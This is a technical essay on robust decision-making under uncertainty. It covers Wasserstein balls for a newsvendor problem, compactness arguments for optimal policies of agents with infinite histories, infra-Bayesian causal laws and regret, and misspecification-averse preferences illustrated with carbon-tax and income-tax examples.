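The seller could also count profit, 4 min(x, d) − x. Profit and stock cost add up to 3d, which doesn't depend on x, so under any single distribution, maximising profit and minimising stock cost lead to the same stock level. Over a set of distributions they can lead to different levels, because the worst case for profit is low demand and the worst case for stock cost is high demand. Since demand cannot fall below zero, the radius can now change the decision. Stocking 12 has a worst-case profit of 25.6 − 4r for radii up to 7, and the dual formula shows that this is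 the best available until r = 6.4, where it reaches zero. Beyond that radius the best level drops straight from 12 to 0.

Byeon found a similar jump in three standard problems of where to build facilities, using five training samples and 20 runs for each radius. With an order-1 ball, the decision matched the plain-average decision at small radii and then switched quickly to the fully pessimistic one. With an order-2 ball, the decision changed gradually, and its median cost on new data was no higher than with order 1 at any radius tested. The difference probably comes from the penalty on small moves. Under order 1, the adversary moves nothing if the penalty per unit of distance is at least as high as the loss's steepness. Under order 2, the penalty for short moves is very small, so the adversary always moves a little.

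*A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) contrasts the order-1 ball with one of infinite order, where r limits the longest distance that any probability is moved instead of the average distance. The effect of the order is easiest to see with a single record, so here the seller has one recorded demand of 10 and the radius is 2. Demand may take any value, including negative values, which represent customers returning goods at the full price.

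| Order of the distance | Best stock, counting stock cost | Best stock, counting profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 11.15 | 8.85 |
| Infinite | 11 | 8 |

The order-2 profit figure comes from Byeon's formula, 10 − (r/2)√(p/(p − c)), with price p = 4 and unit cost c = 1. With higher-order distances, the stock therefore does change with the radius, but whether it rises or falls depends on what is counted. At these margins, she should stock up to the 75th percentile of demand. One record is as likely to lie above the median as below it, so raising the stock is the better adjustment, but counting profit lowers it.

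Stock cost is the seller's regret against someone who knew the day's demand in advance, which helps explain the appeal of regret in such problems. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) also uses a newsvendor, the usual name for this kind of seller. It argues that maximising worst-case profit can give up a lot of profit when the true distribution is favorable, and proposes a rule based on regret over the same ball.

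### How much data the guarantee needs

As with the device, the worst-case value is a reliable bound if the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. A relative-entropy ball around the records cannot do so when demand is continuous, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out, because no continuous distribution has a finite relative entropy from a handful of records. For the transport distance, and for data with m dimensions and tails that fall off fast enough, they use the radius

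r = [log(c₁/δ) / (c₂N)]^(1/max(m, 2))

once N is large enough. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the tails and on m, and the case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula.

The seller's data have one dimension, so we can calculate a radius directly. Suppose demand never exceeds 20. On a line, the transport distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the curve from N records is within √(1.84/N) of the true one at every point, with probability at least 95%. The distance is then at most 20√(1.84/N), which is about 12 for five records. This is well above the threshold of 6.4, so a seller who counts profit and insists on this guarantee should stock nothing. If new records left the threshold unchanged, she would need 19 in all before stocking anything. As Simeone notes, dropping assumptions about the environment reduces bias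 but typically requires more data.

In higher dimensions, the radius shrinks much more slowly as records are added. Halving it takes four times as many records with one product, but 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many with ten products whose demands vary together. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, two distributions are a small distance apart only if every 1-Lipschitz function has nearly the same average under both. One such function is the distance from a point to the nearest record. Its average over the records is zero, but with N records and m products its true expectation shrinks only like N^(−1/m), since N points leave large gaps in a space of many dimensions.

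No seller has a loss like that function. If her total cost is the sum of the stock costs of ten products, she needs only ten one-dimensional averages to be accurate, and the error in each shrinks like 1/√N. The ball does not have to contain the true distribution, as long as the worst-case expected loss over the ball is at least the true expected loss. Rui Gao's *Finite-sample guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization: Breaking the curse of dimensionality* (2022) gives guarantees that avoid the slow rate for particular classes of loss. Byeon objects that these results, especially those for order 2, require the loss to be differentiable in the data, but stock costs and similar two-stage costs usually are not.

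Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the radius from their theorem in practice. It makes the ball larger than necessary, since the guarantee can hold even when the ball does not contain the true distribution, and its formula ignores what the data look like. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on records held back from the fitting. In their simulations, an investor divided money among ten assets after seeing 30, 300 or 3,000 past returns. The portfolio performed better on new data as the radius grew to a critical value, then worse beyond it. With a radius chosen on held-back data, the robust portfolios tended to beat those fitted to plain averages. The returns came from a fixed normal distribution, so the simulations provide evidence about small samples but little about a market that changes. Choosing the radius this way also weakens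 the original guarantee, since the theorem covers a radius fixed before the data arrive.

### Choosing what counts as near

An older approach fixes moments, such as the mean and variance, and includes every distribution that has them. Herbert Scarf solved the newsvendor's problem this way in 1958. The five records have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16, for which his rule gives a stock of about 11.8. The rule gives the same answer for profit and for stock cost, because fixing the mean fixes the average of 3d. Gao and Kleywegt call it curious to assume that someone knows certain moments exactly and nothing else about the distribution. They also cite evidence that the worst case puts all demand on two values, and that the resulting decision does poorly under more likely distributions. However, moment sets are often easier to compute with, and the two approaches can be combined.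 *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints* (Singh and Zhang, 2020) adds moment constraints to a transport ball and applies the method to car sales.

Kernel distances keep the form of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula but replace the 1-Lipschitz functions with a smaller class of smooth functions, defined by a chosen similarity function (the kernel). For a bounded kernel, the distance between the distribution of the N records and the true distribution shrinks like 1/√N in any number of dimensions. But the guarantee applies directly only to losses in the class, and a stock cost with a sharp corner at x may lie outside it.

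All of these sets rest on a judgement about which distributions are close to the reference, and a transport distance requires the most explicit one. For demand in units of a single product, the ordinary difference between two quantities is a natural distance. For temperature and rainfall together, someone has to decide how many millimetres of rain count as much as one degree, and switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit makes every temperature change 1.8 times as large. Giving each feature its own budget avoids this exchange rate but requires choosing several radii instead of one. The colors in Ellsberg's urn have no natural distance between them. If we set the distance between any two different colors to 1, the transport distance equals the total variation distance and depends only on how much probability is moved.

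## An agent with an infinite future: why compactness and closure matter

When the seller stocked 20 units, her transport ball contained no worst distribution. This hardly matters when she is choosing one day's stock, because she can compute the limit that the expected cost approaches and compare it with the limits for other stock levels. An agent that acts forever can have a more serious problem, because for every policy there may be a better one. Both problems disappear if the possible futures, the distributions over them and the policies all form compact spaces, and if the loss is continuous.

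### Worst cases that no distribution attains

Suppose the outcome is a whole number n = 1, 2, 3, … and the loss is 1 − 1/n. Someone who knows nothing about n uses the set of all distributions on these numbers. If n is certain to be 10, the loss is 0.9, and if n is certain to be 1,000, it is 0.999. The supremum of the expected loss is 1, but no distribution attains it because every possible loss is below 1. As the expected loss approaches 1, the distributions put their probability on larger and larger numbers. The probability of any finite range therefore tends to zero, and the sequence does not converge to any distribution.

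A set of distributions is tight if, for every ε > 0, some compact set of outcomes has probability at least 1 − ε under every distribution in the set. Tightness alone does not guarantee that a worst distribution exists. Suppose a shop knows only that it sells one unit a day on average, and it loses 1 on each day without a sale. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* considers the distributions with mean 1 that give probability 1/(i + 1) to a demand of i + 1 and the rest to a demand of zero. The chance of a day without a sale is i/(i + 1), which approaches 1 as i grows, but the limiting distribution makes zero demand certain, so its mean is 0 and it lies outside the set. The set of distributions with mean 1 is therefore not closed, although it is tight, since a mean of 1 leaves at most a 1/k chance of selling k units or more. If demand cannot exceed 20, the set is compact and a worst distribution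 exists. It gives probability 1/20 to a demand of 20 and 19/20 to zero, for an expected loss of 0.95.

The loss can also cause the failure. For example, an agent's loss might be 1 − 1/n if an alarm first sounds at step n and 0 if it never sounds. The supremum is again 1, and again no distribution attains it. As n grows, an alarm that first sounds at step n becomes more like one that never sounds, but the loss rises towards 1 and then drops to 0 at the limit.

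A similar jump can leave the agent without a best policy. Suppose the agent controls the alarm and its loss is 1/n if it first sounds the alarm at step n and 1 if it never does. Delaying the alarm by one more step always reduces the loss, but never sounding it is as bad as sounding it at step 1. The infimum of the loss is therefore 0, and no policy attains it.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives conditions that rule out all failures of the first kind. A worst distribution exists if the set is compact under weak convergence and the loss is bounded above and upper semicontinuous, meaning it cannot drop at a limit. The listener's loss is not upper semicontinuous, and the seller's stock cost is continuous but has no upper bound.

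Discounting supplies both properties. Let ℓₜ, between 0 and 1, be the loss at step t, and let the total loss of a history h be

L(h) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ ℓₜ, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …,

for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. If each silent step before the first alarm costs 1, then an alarm after n silent steps costs 1 − γⁿ in total, and endless silence costs 1. The total no longer jumps at the limit, and certain silence is the worst distribution.

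### A compact space of infinite histories

An infinite history is an endless sequence of pairs, each made up of an action and the observation that follows it. Assume that there are finitely many actions and finitely many observations. The distance between two different histories is

d(h, h′) = γᵗ, where t is the first step at which they differ,

and the distance from a history to itself is 0. With γ = 0.95, histories that first differ at step 10 are 0.60 apart, and histories that first differ at step 100 are 0.006 apart. A continuous function of the history is then one that we can calculate to any required accuracy from a long enough opening stretch. The discounted loss is an example. If two histories agree at steps 0 to T − 1, their total losses differ by at most (1 − γ)(γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + …) = γᵀ.

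By Tychonoff's theorem, any product of compact spaces is compact. The set of action–observation pairs is finite and therefore compact, so the product of infinitely many copies of it, whose points are the infinite histories, is also compact. This compactness holds under the distance d because d and the product topology agree on which histories are close to h, namely those that share a long opening with it.

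We can also check compactness directly. In any infinite sequence of histories, infinitely many begin with the same pair, because only finitely many pairs can come first. Among these, infinitely many share the same second pair, and so on. Picking one history from each stage gives a subsequence whose members agree on longer and longer openings, so it converges. The argument fails with infinitely many possible observations, because the first observation could be 1 in one history, 2 in the next, and so on, so that no two histories begin with the same pair.

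Prokhorov's theorem states that a set of distributions is weakly compact exactly when it is tight and weakly closed. Every set of distributions over a compact space is tight, because the whole space can serve as the compact set that holds nearly all the probability. The space of infinite histories is compact, so the set of all distributions over it is weakly compact, and so is every credal set of these distributions. If the loss is continuous, every credal set therefore contains a worst distribution.

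### Why total variation distance will not do

Let h be the history in which the alarm never sounds, and let hₙ be the one in which it sounds only at step n. The distribution that makes hₙ certain is at transport distance γⁿ from the one that makes h certain, because all the probability moves a distance of γⁿ, and this tends to zero as n grows. But their total variation distance is 1 for every n, since "the alarm never sounds" has probability 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Any two distributions that make different histories among h₁, h₂, h₃, … certain are also at total variation distance 1, so no subsequence converges in that distance, and the set of all distributions is not compact under it.

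With finitely many outcomes, the choice of distance doesn't matter because the same sequences converge under both. With infinitely many, a stricter notion of convergence makes more sets closed but fewer compact. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes the same trade-off for convergence among options instead of distributions, and uses compactness of the set of options to show that an optimal option exists.

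The choice of distance also affects what a credal set can express. Suppose the agent knows that the alarm will sound eventually, but has no idea when. The set of distributions that make this certain is closed under total variation distance but not under transport distance, where the distributions concentrated on h₁, h₂, h₃, … converge to endless silence. Its closure under transport distance contains every distribution, because adding an alarm at step n to each silent history moves any distribution by at most γⁿ. Knowing that the alarm will sound eventually therefore doesn't help an agent that uses the worst-case rule with a continuous loss.

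This seems right when each silent step incurs a loss, since the promise doesn't limit the delay. A promise with a deadline does help. The event "the alarm sounds by step 100" depends on finitely many steps, so its probability varies continuously with the distribution. The distributions that give it at least a 90% chance therefore form a closed set.

### Causal laws and the distance between sets

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of a bird choosing among three levers, which deliver seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. These probabilities define an environment, a function that takes the history so far and the next action and returns a distribution over the next observation. That distribution can depend on the history. For example, a lever could deliver seeds for certain unless the bird has just used it. Given an environment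 μ and a policy π, multiplying the probabilities of the successive actions and observations gives the probability of any finite history. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, exactly one distribution over infinite histories, written μ^π, matches all these probabilities.

A causal law replaces the single environment with a set E of environments. It assigns to each policy π the set

Λ(π) = { μ^π : μ in E },

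where E must be such that every Λ(π) is a credal set. For example, suppose lever 1 delivers seeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, which may change from step to step and depend on everything the bird has done, while lever 2 delivers them with probability exactly 0.5. If a step without seeds costs 1, always using lever 1 has a worst-case loss of 0.6, and always using lever 2 has a loss of 0.5. Of these two levers, the worst-case rule selects lever 2, even though lever 1 may be much better.

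A law can also describe opponents like the predictor that chose its question to suit the bet. The worst environment in E may differ between policies, so it is enough for E to contain, for every policy, an environment that behaves as a predictor of that policy would.

To say that similar policies lead to similar credal sets, we need a distance between sets. For two credal sets Ψ and Φ, define

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of W(μ, ν),

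where W is the transport distance. This measures how far the most remote member of Ψ lies from Φ. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of D(Ψ → Φ) and D(Φ → Ψ). For an urn with distance 1 between the colors, let Ψ be the interval [0, 1/4] for the chance of red and Φ the interval [0, 1/2]. Then D(Ψ → Φ) = 0, because every member of Ψ is also in Φ, but D(Φ → Ψ) = 1/4, so the Hausdorff distance is 1/4. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use only one direction, because they want to know whether a hypothesis could have produced what the agent believes, and a set can produce anything that one of its subsets can.

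The credal sets over a compact space also form a compact space under the Hausdorff distance, which lets us ask whether a sequence of credal sets converges. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) studies this question for rules that update a credal set repeatedly, and develops fixed-point theorems for them.

### Why a best policy exists

Each policy here is deterministic, so it assigns one action to each finite history. There are countably many finite histories and finitely many actions, so the set of policies is compact by Tychonoff's theorem (or by the same selection argument as before). A sequence of policies converges to π if, for every T, its members eventually agree with π on every history shorter than T.

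Let π and π′ agree on every history shorter than T. In any environment μ, they then give the same probabilities for the first T steps. We can therefore turn μ^π into μ^π′ by moving probability only between histories that share their first T steps, and no such move is longer than γᵀ. So the transport distance between μ^π and μ^π′ is at most γᵀ for every μ in E. Each member of Λ(π) is therefore within γᵀ of some member of Λ(π′), and vice versa, so the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is at most γᵀ, which makes the law continuous in the policy.

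Now let V(π) be the worst-case expected loss over Λ(π), and let μ^π be the worst distribution there. Its partner μ^π′ lies within γᵀ of it. The discounted loss changes by no more than the distance between two histories, so by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula its expectation under μ^π′ is lower by at most γᵀ. Therefore V(π′) ≥ V(π) − γᵀ. Swapping the policies gives the opposite inequality, and so

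|V(π) − V(π′)| ≤ γᵀ.

With γ = 0.95, two policies that agree for the first 100 steps have worst-case losses within 0.006 of each other, whatever they do afterwards and whichever law applies. This bound no longer holds for other continuous losses, but V is still continuous, because Lipschitz functions can approximate any continuous function on a compact space arbitrarily closely. V also remains continuous if the loss function varies continuously with the policy, since changing the loss function changes V by at most the largest gap between the old function and the new one.

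Finally, take a sequence of policies whose worst-case losses approach the infimum. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a policy π*, and by continuity V(π*) equals the infimum, so π* is optimal. The same argument shows that the limit of a sequence of optimal policies is optimal.

We need closure to guarantee that a worst distribution exists, but not that a best policy does. If Λ(π) isn't closed, we can define V(π) as a supremum, and the bound of γᵀ still holds because it holds for each environment. To guarantee a best policy, we do need the set of policies to be compact and the loss to be continuous. The agent that controls the alarm has a compact set of policies but no best one, because its loss is discontinuous.

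The proof gives no practical way to find the policy. Comparing plans for the first 90 steps is enough to come within 0.01 of the optimum at γ = 0.95. But with two actions and two observations, a 90-step plan must specify an action for each of 2⁹⁰ − 1 situations, so there are 2^(2⁹⁰ − 1) possible plans. Even for five steps, there are about 2.1 billion. Diffractor and Vanessa proved that an optimal policy exists for a broader class of objects than credal sets. They now refer beginners to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of their own sequence.

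### Learning which law holds

So far the agent knows the law. Suppose instead that it has a countable list of laws Λ₁, Λ₂, … and a prior that gives law i the probability ζᵢ. It can choose the policy that minimises the average worst-case loss, Σ ζᵢ Vᵢ(π). Each Vᵢ changes by at most γᵀ between policies that agree for T steps, so their average does too, and an optimal policy again exists.

The regret of a policy π under law i is Vᵢ(π) minus the smallest value of Vᵢ that any policy achieves, and it is always between 0 and 1. Learning takes time, so a fair test gives the distant future more and more weight by letting γ tend to 1. A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that tends to zero under every law in the class as γ tends to 1.

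Some small classes aren't learnable. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* takes an example from Marcus Hutter, in which going left at the first step leads to heaven forever, with a loss of 0, and going right leads to hell forever, with a loss of 1. A second environment reverses the two. If the agent goes left with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1 for every γ, however patient the agent is, because a wrong first step leads into a trap it can never leave.

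Without traps, a class can be learnable even when its laws restrict very little. Suppose one law requires lever 1 to deliver seeds with probability at least 0.7 at every step and places no restriction on lever 2, while a second law does the reverse. The best worst-case loss is 0.3 under either law. The bird can use lever 1 until its success rate falls below 70% by a larger margin than chance plausibly explains, then switch to lever 2 for good. If that margin and the probability of switching by mistake shrink at suitable rates as γ approaches 1, the regret tends to zero under both laws. If lever 1 keeps delivering seeds 70% of the time, the bird never finds out whether lever 2 delivers them every time, but it still has no regret because regret is measured only against the best worst-case loss.

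The main result concerns a countable, learnable class of laws. If the prior gives every law in the class a positive probability, then the policies that minimise the average worst-case loss learn the class, so the agent doesn't need a specially designed learning policy.

To prove this, note first that the smallest value of Vᵢ doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so minimising average loss is the same as minimising average regret. Let σ be a family of policies that learns the class, and let B(γ) be its average regret under the prior. Given any ε, choose N so that the laws after the first N have a total probability below ε/2. They contribute less than ε/2 to B(γ), since regret is at most 1. The regret under each of the first N laws tends to zero, so once γ is close enough to 1 their contribution is also below ε/2. Hence B(γ) tends to zero. The optimal policies have an average regret of at most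 B(γ), and no regret is negative, so

regret under law i ≤ B(γ)/ζᵢ,

which tends to zero for every i.

Dividing by ζᵢ makes the guarantee uneven. An average regret of 0.001 limits the regret to 0.1 under a law with prior probability 1/100, but gives no useful limit for a law with prior probability one in a million. For a law with prior probability zero there is no guarantee, since the agent can do arbitrarily badly under it without affecting the average. The list must therefore be countable, because no prior can give every member of an uncountable class a positive probability.

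If the true environment belongs to the set E behind one of the laws, the agent's actual expected loss is at most that law's best worst-case loss plus the regret, even if the environment itself isn't on any list. If it belongs to several of these sets, the bound holds for each of their laws, including the most favourable, as Appel and Kosoy point out for their own framework. So a rough law that is easy to learn can protect the agent from the start, and a more precise one can improve its results later.

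An agent that has no basis for assigning probabilities to the environments within a law may have no basis for assigning them to the laws either. The prior is easier to defend as a way of deciding which laws the agent should learn first. Complicated laws take longer to learn, and a low prior probability gives their regret less weight. Someone who still objects can drop the prior and require low regret under every law at once, as Appel and Kosoy do when they derive numerical bounds.

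### Taking the closed convex hull

A description of a problem often produces a set of distributions that is neither closed nor convex. The smallest credal set that contains it is its closed convex hull. We form the hull by adding all mixtures of the set's members and then all limits. As before, adding mixtures doesn't change the worst-case expectation. Adding limits doesn't change it either if the loss is continuous, because the expected loss under a limit is then a limit of the members' expected losses.

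Conversely, two sets with the same worst-case expectations have the same closed convex hull, because a credal set can be recovered from its worst-case expectations, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem and, for finite spaces, in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025). An agent that judges its options only by worst-case expectations of continuous losses will judge them the same way if it replaces a set with its closed convex hull.

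We can also use the equivalence in reverse, to replace a large set by a small one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that every distribution symmetric about zero is a mixture of fair coin tosses between a number θ and −θ. Suppose the seller expects to sell 10 units, with a symmetric error of at most 4. To find her worst-case cost, she only needs to check the coin tosses between 10 + θ and 10 − θ for θ from 0 to 4. A stock of 10 costs 2θ on average, or up to 8. A stock of 14 costs 4 on average for every θ, and no other stock level has a lower worst-case cost.

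For causal laws, a lottery between two environments is itself an environment, so mixing environments always gives another environment. If the agent has a 40% chance of facing Hutter's original environment and a 60% chance of facing the reversed one, then going left leads to heaven with probability 0.4, and after one step in heaven the agent is certain to stay there. This combined environment describes the lottery correctly for every policy.

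But the hull also contains distributions under which the flips are not independent, as with the coin whose bias was either 0.9 or 0.1. Under an even mixture of those two biases, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.82. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, if the set contains every fixed bias from 0 to 1, its hull contains every distribution under which the order of the flips doesn't matter. A credal set therefore cannot represent the claim that the flips are independent with an unknown bias.

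Whether replacing the original pair with its hull matters depends on how the agent uses the set. The chance of winning a bet that two flips match is 0.82 under both biases and under every mixture of them. But the number of heads in 100 flips has a standard deviation of 3 under either bias and about 40 under the even mixture, because the mixture's mean is 50 while the actual number is usually near 10 or 90. Variance is not an expectation of a fixed function, so an agent that penalised variance directly could choose differently with the hull than with the original pair.

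### Randomising with a deterministic policy

All the policies above are deterministic, although a private coin raised the bettor's guarantee from 0 to 0.05 against the predictor. In a single known environment, randomising cannot help, because a randomised policy is a lottery over deterministic ones, as a commenter on *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains. For example, choosing left or right by a fair coin in each of two turns is the same as drawing one of four fixed plans, each with probability 1/4. The lottery's expected loss is the average of the four plans' losses, so some plan does at least as well. The *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* also shows that the optimal policy for one environment can be deterministic.

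That argument fails for a causal law, because the worst environment can differ from plan to plan. A lottery over plans is evaluated against one environment at a time, so its worst-case loss is at most the average of the plans' worst-case losses and may be below all of them. Randomisation closes this gap in the minimax theorem.

We can still write a randomised policy as a deterministic one by treating the randomisation as part of the environment. The agent's action becomes the choice of a lottery over the old actions, and its observation becomes the action that the lottery selected together with the ordinary observation that followed. The policy is deterministic because it assigns one lottery to each history. If the agent can choose from finitely many lotteries, all the results above apply unchanged. If it can choose any lottery, it has infinitely many actions, but they form a compact set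 and the arguments need only small changes.

In this form, the law has to specify how the coin behaves. Against the predictor, betting by coin is worthwhile if every environment in E makes the toss fair and independent of the question, but not if E also contains environments in which the predictor foresees the toss. A theory that starts from randomised policies assumes a source of chance that nothing in the environment can predict or influence, whereas here the agent can be unsure about the quality of its coin too.

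## A policymaker whose models are all approximations

An agent with a list of causal laws has a guarantee as long as the true environment belongs to the set associated with at least one law. A government choosing a carbon tax can't count on this. Its climate-economy models link emissions to warming and warming to economic losses, and each one leaves things out on purpose. Applying the worst-case rule to these models protects the government against picking the wrong one, but not against all of them being wrong.

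Suppose a policymaker must decide whether to impose a tax that costs 15 and would prevent a climate loss of 100. The probability of the loss is 0.08 under one model and 0.12 under another, so the expected loss without the tax is 8 or 12. Both are less than 15, so the worst-case rule rejects the tax. But the tax is worth having if the true probability is above 0.15, which is not far from the second model's 0.12.

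### A penalty for leaving the models

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use climate policy as their motivating example, though they put no numbers to it. They call the models that the government has reasons for "structured" and collect them in a set Q. All other distributions are unstructured. They have no scientific story behind them, and they serve only to check how a decision would turn out if the structured models were wrong. In terms of losses, the criterion values an option at

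max over all p of { E_p[L] − min over q in Q of c(p, q) },

where the penalty c(p, q) is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. An adversary may choose any distribution but pays for its distance from the nearest structured model.

If the penalty is θ times the relative entropy of p to q, the criterion becomes the multiplier value from the device example, taken under the least favourable model:

max over q in Q of θ log E_q[exp(L/θ)].

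At θ = 117, going without the tax has a value of 12.0 under the first model and 17.6 under the second. The government uses the larger figure, so it adopts the tax. The adversary starts from the second model and raises the probability of the loss from 0.12 to 0.243. This brings the expected loss to 24.3, and subtracting the penalty of 6.7 gives 17.6. The government would adopt the tax at any θ below about 200.

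As θ goes to infinity, the penalty confines the adversary to Q, and the criterion returns to the worst-case rule, with a value of 12. If Q contains a single model, the criterion reduces to the multiplier preferences used for the device. Penalising half the chi-squared divergence instead gives the mean plus the variance divided by 2θ, provided θ is large enough. For the second model this is 16.5.

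### What the axioms require

The axioms describe two rankings of the options. The first contains only comparisons that the government could defend to others, and it may leave some pairs unranked. The second determines what the government does, so it must rank every pair.

Two axioms connect the two rankings. Consistency requires the government to follow the first ranking whenever it ranks the options. Caution requires the government to choose a certain option over an uncertain one unless the first ranking places the uncertain one at least as high. With θ = 117, paying 15 for certain under the tax is worse than having no tax under the first model and better under the second. The first ranking therefore doesn't rank the two options, and caution requires the government to choose the tax. If the government trusted its models completely, having no tax would be better under both, and consistency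 would require it to reject the tax.

The remaining axioms relate the rankings to Q. If one option is better than another under each model separately, after allowing for that model's possible errors, it is better under all of them together. Removing a model from Q can't overturn a comparison. Two options that give the same result with probability one under every model are equally good. Another axiom gives the models in Q and their mixtures a special status among distributions, and another is a technical continuity condition.

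The first ranking satisfies only the weak form of certainty independence used for variational preferences. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if the ranking satisfied Gilboa and Schmeidler's stronger form, the criterion would reduce to the worst-case rule over Q. They conclude that someone who applies that rule to her models is averse to ambiguity but neutral towards misspecification.

This conclusion depends on taking Q as given. A supporter of the worst-case rule could add to the set every distribution within a relative entropy of 0.004 of a model. The set would then include 0.15, and with any larger radius the government would adopt the tax. The advantage of the penalty is that it distinguishes between the models the government has reasons for and the ones it added as a precaution.

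### One alarming model

The most alarming model can strongly influence a cautious decision. Suppose a third model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a loss of 1,000, which the tax would also prevent. The expected loss under this model is only 1, but its penalised value at θ = 117 is about 213, so the government would pay up to 213 for the tax. If no model includes the larger loss, a relative-entropy penalty keeps its probability at zero. The decision can therefore depend on whether one research group's model is on the list.

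Without caution, the government can combine its models less severely, for example by averaging their penalised values using prior weights. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret a model's weight as the probability that it is the best approximation on the list. The weight can't be the probability that the model is true, since the government believes that none of them is. With equal weights on the original two models, the average is 14.8 and the government rejects the tax. It would adopt the tax only if the second model's weight were above 0.54. Adding the third model with a weight of 1/100 brings the average to 16.8, which is also high enough for the government to adopt the tax but is far below 213.

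*Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli, 2025) generalises this into two steps. The decision-maker first asks, for each model, how she would value an option if she learned that this model fits best. The penalty c represents how much she would still distrust it. She then combines these values in a way that reflects her attitude to ambiguity, meaning not knowing which model fits best. The table gives the value of going without the tax for two attitudes to misspecification and three to ambiguity. Each entry in the middle column is 10 times the logarithm of the average of exp(value/10), which gives more weight to the worse model than averaging the values would.

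| | Equal average | Average with some ambiguity aversion | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trusted (θ infinite) | 10.0 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Models doubted (θ = 117) | 14.8 | 15.2 | 17.6 |

At a price of 15, only the last two entries in the bottom row favour the tax. The criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues fixes the last column, so two governments can differ only in how far they trust their models. Maselli shows that we can compare two people's aversion to misspecification using only their penalties, and their aversion to ambiguity using only how they combine values.

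The two attitudes are harder to measure than to define. Aydogan and colleagues could measure them with cards because they controlled the decks. But nobody can tell a government which climate model will fit best and then observe whether it still hesitates.

### What a misspecified Bayesian learns

The decision makers so far have not learned from data. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a simple example of what can go wrong when a Bayesian learns from data without doubting her models. A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the bettor considers only 0.9 and 0.4, and initially treats them as equally likely. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0.

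After 100 flips with 60 heads, her odds in favour of 0.4 are about ten billion to one. She keeps betting on tails, expecting to gain 0.2 a flip, but loses 0.2 on average. A result Berk published in 1966 implies that her posterior concentrates on the model to which the truth has the smallest relative entropy. The relative entropy is 0.081 for the model 0.4 and 0.311 for 0.9. Economists call the best-fitting value pseudo-true. It makes the data most likely, but it does not necessarily identify the profitable bet.

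When actions affect the data, which model fits best can depend on the action taken. Esponda and Pouzo (2016) defined a Berk–Nash equilibrium as an action that is best given beliefs concentrated on the models that best fit the data the action generates. For example, a worker faces a progressive income tax but assumes that the tax rate is the same at every income. If she earns 1, she pays an average rate of 1/4. If she earns 2, she pays 1/2, and the extra effort costs her 0.4. After tax and the cost of effort, she would have 0.75 from earning 1 and 0.6 from earning 2.

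But a worker who already earns 2 sees an average rate of 1/2 and assumes that it would also apply to an income of 1, leaving her with only 0.5, so she goes on earning 2. Her belief fits the rate she pays, and she never earns the income it is wrong about.

### Doubt that depends on the fit

Lanzani lets the penalty rate respond to the evidence. The decision-maker updates her weights on the models by Bayes' rule and averages their penalised values. She also compares the likelihood of the data under her best model with their likelihood under the best distribution in a much wider class. The log of this ratio, divided by the number of observations, measures the misfit, and she sets

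θ = c / misfit

for some constant c. A good fit raises θ towards infinity and makes her an ordinary Bayesian, while a poor fit lowers it.

In the coin example, the misfit settles at 0.081. With c = 0.1, θ is about 1.2 and betting on tails is worth −0.19, so she doesn't bet. The same happens for any c below 0.2. Doubting her models saves her from the loss, but she still doesn't find the best bet, heads, which would earn her 0.2 a flip, because she never considered a model that would lead her to it.

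Lanzani proves that this rule can meet two standards, to within any chosen tolerance. The policymaker's long-run average payoff is at least what she could guarantee against every outcome, and if her models are nearly right, it is close to the best available. Rules under which doubt grows much faster or much slower than the misfit fail one of the standards in some problems. The proof assumes that the same model fits best whatever she does. It also doesn't provide a single c that works in every problem, so she still has to use judgement, now to choose c instead of θ.

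If the policymaker's behaviour settles down while her models are wrong, where it settles depends on how quickly she reacts to surprises. If she is too lenient with her models, she ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. If she is too demanding and treats a short run of surprises as proof that her models are wrong, she ends up applying the worst-case rule to everything they allow. Under Lanzani's rule, she doubts her best model in proportion to how badly it fits the data her own action produces.

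### Workers and tax schedules

The worker's tax rate also varies at random, with a variance of 1 that she believes is 2, so the misfit is 0.097. Because her payoff is normally distributed, the rule's penalty lowers its value by the variance divided by 2θ. Earning twice as much quadruples the variance. With c = 0.5, a worker who earns 2 values that income at −0.17 and an income of 1 at 0.31, so she cuts back to 1. She then pays a tax rate of 1/4 and values an income of 2 at 0.33 and an income of 1 at 0.56, so she stays at 1.

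These figures correct slips in the published arithmetic. Lanzani uses c = 10, but at that value the worker would keep earning 2. She gives up the higher income only when c is below about 2.9, and she settles at the lower income only when c is below about 0.83.

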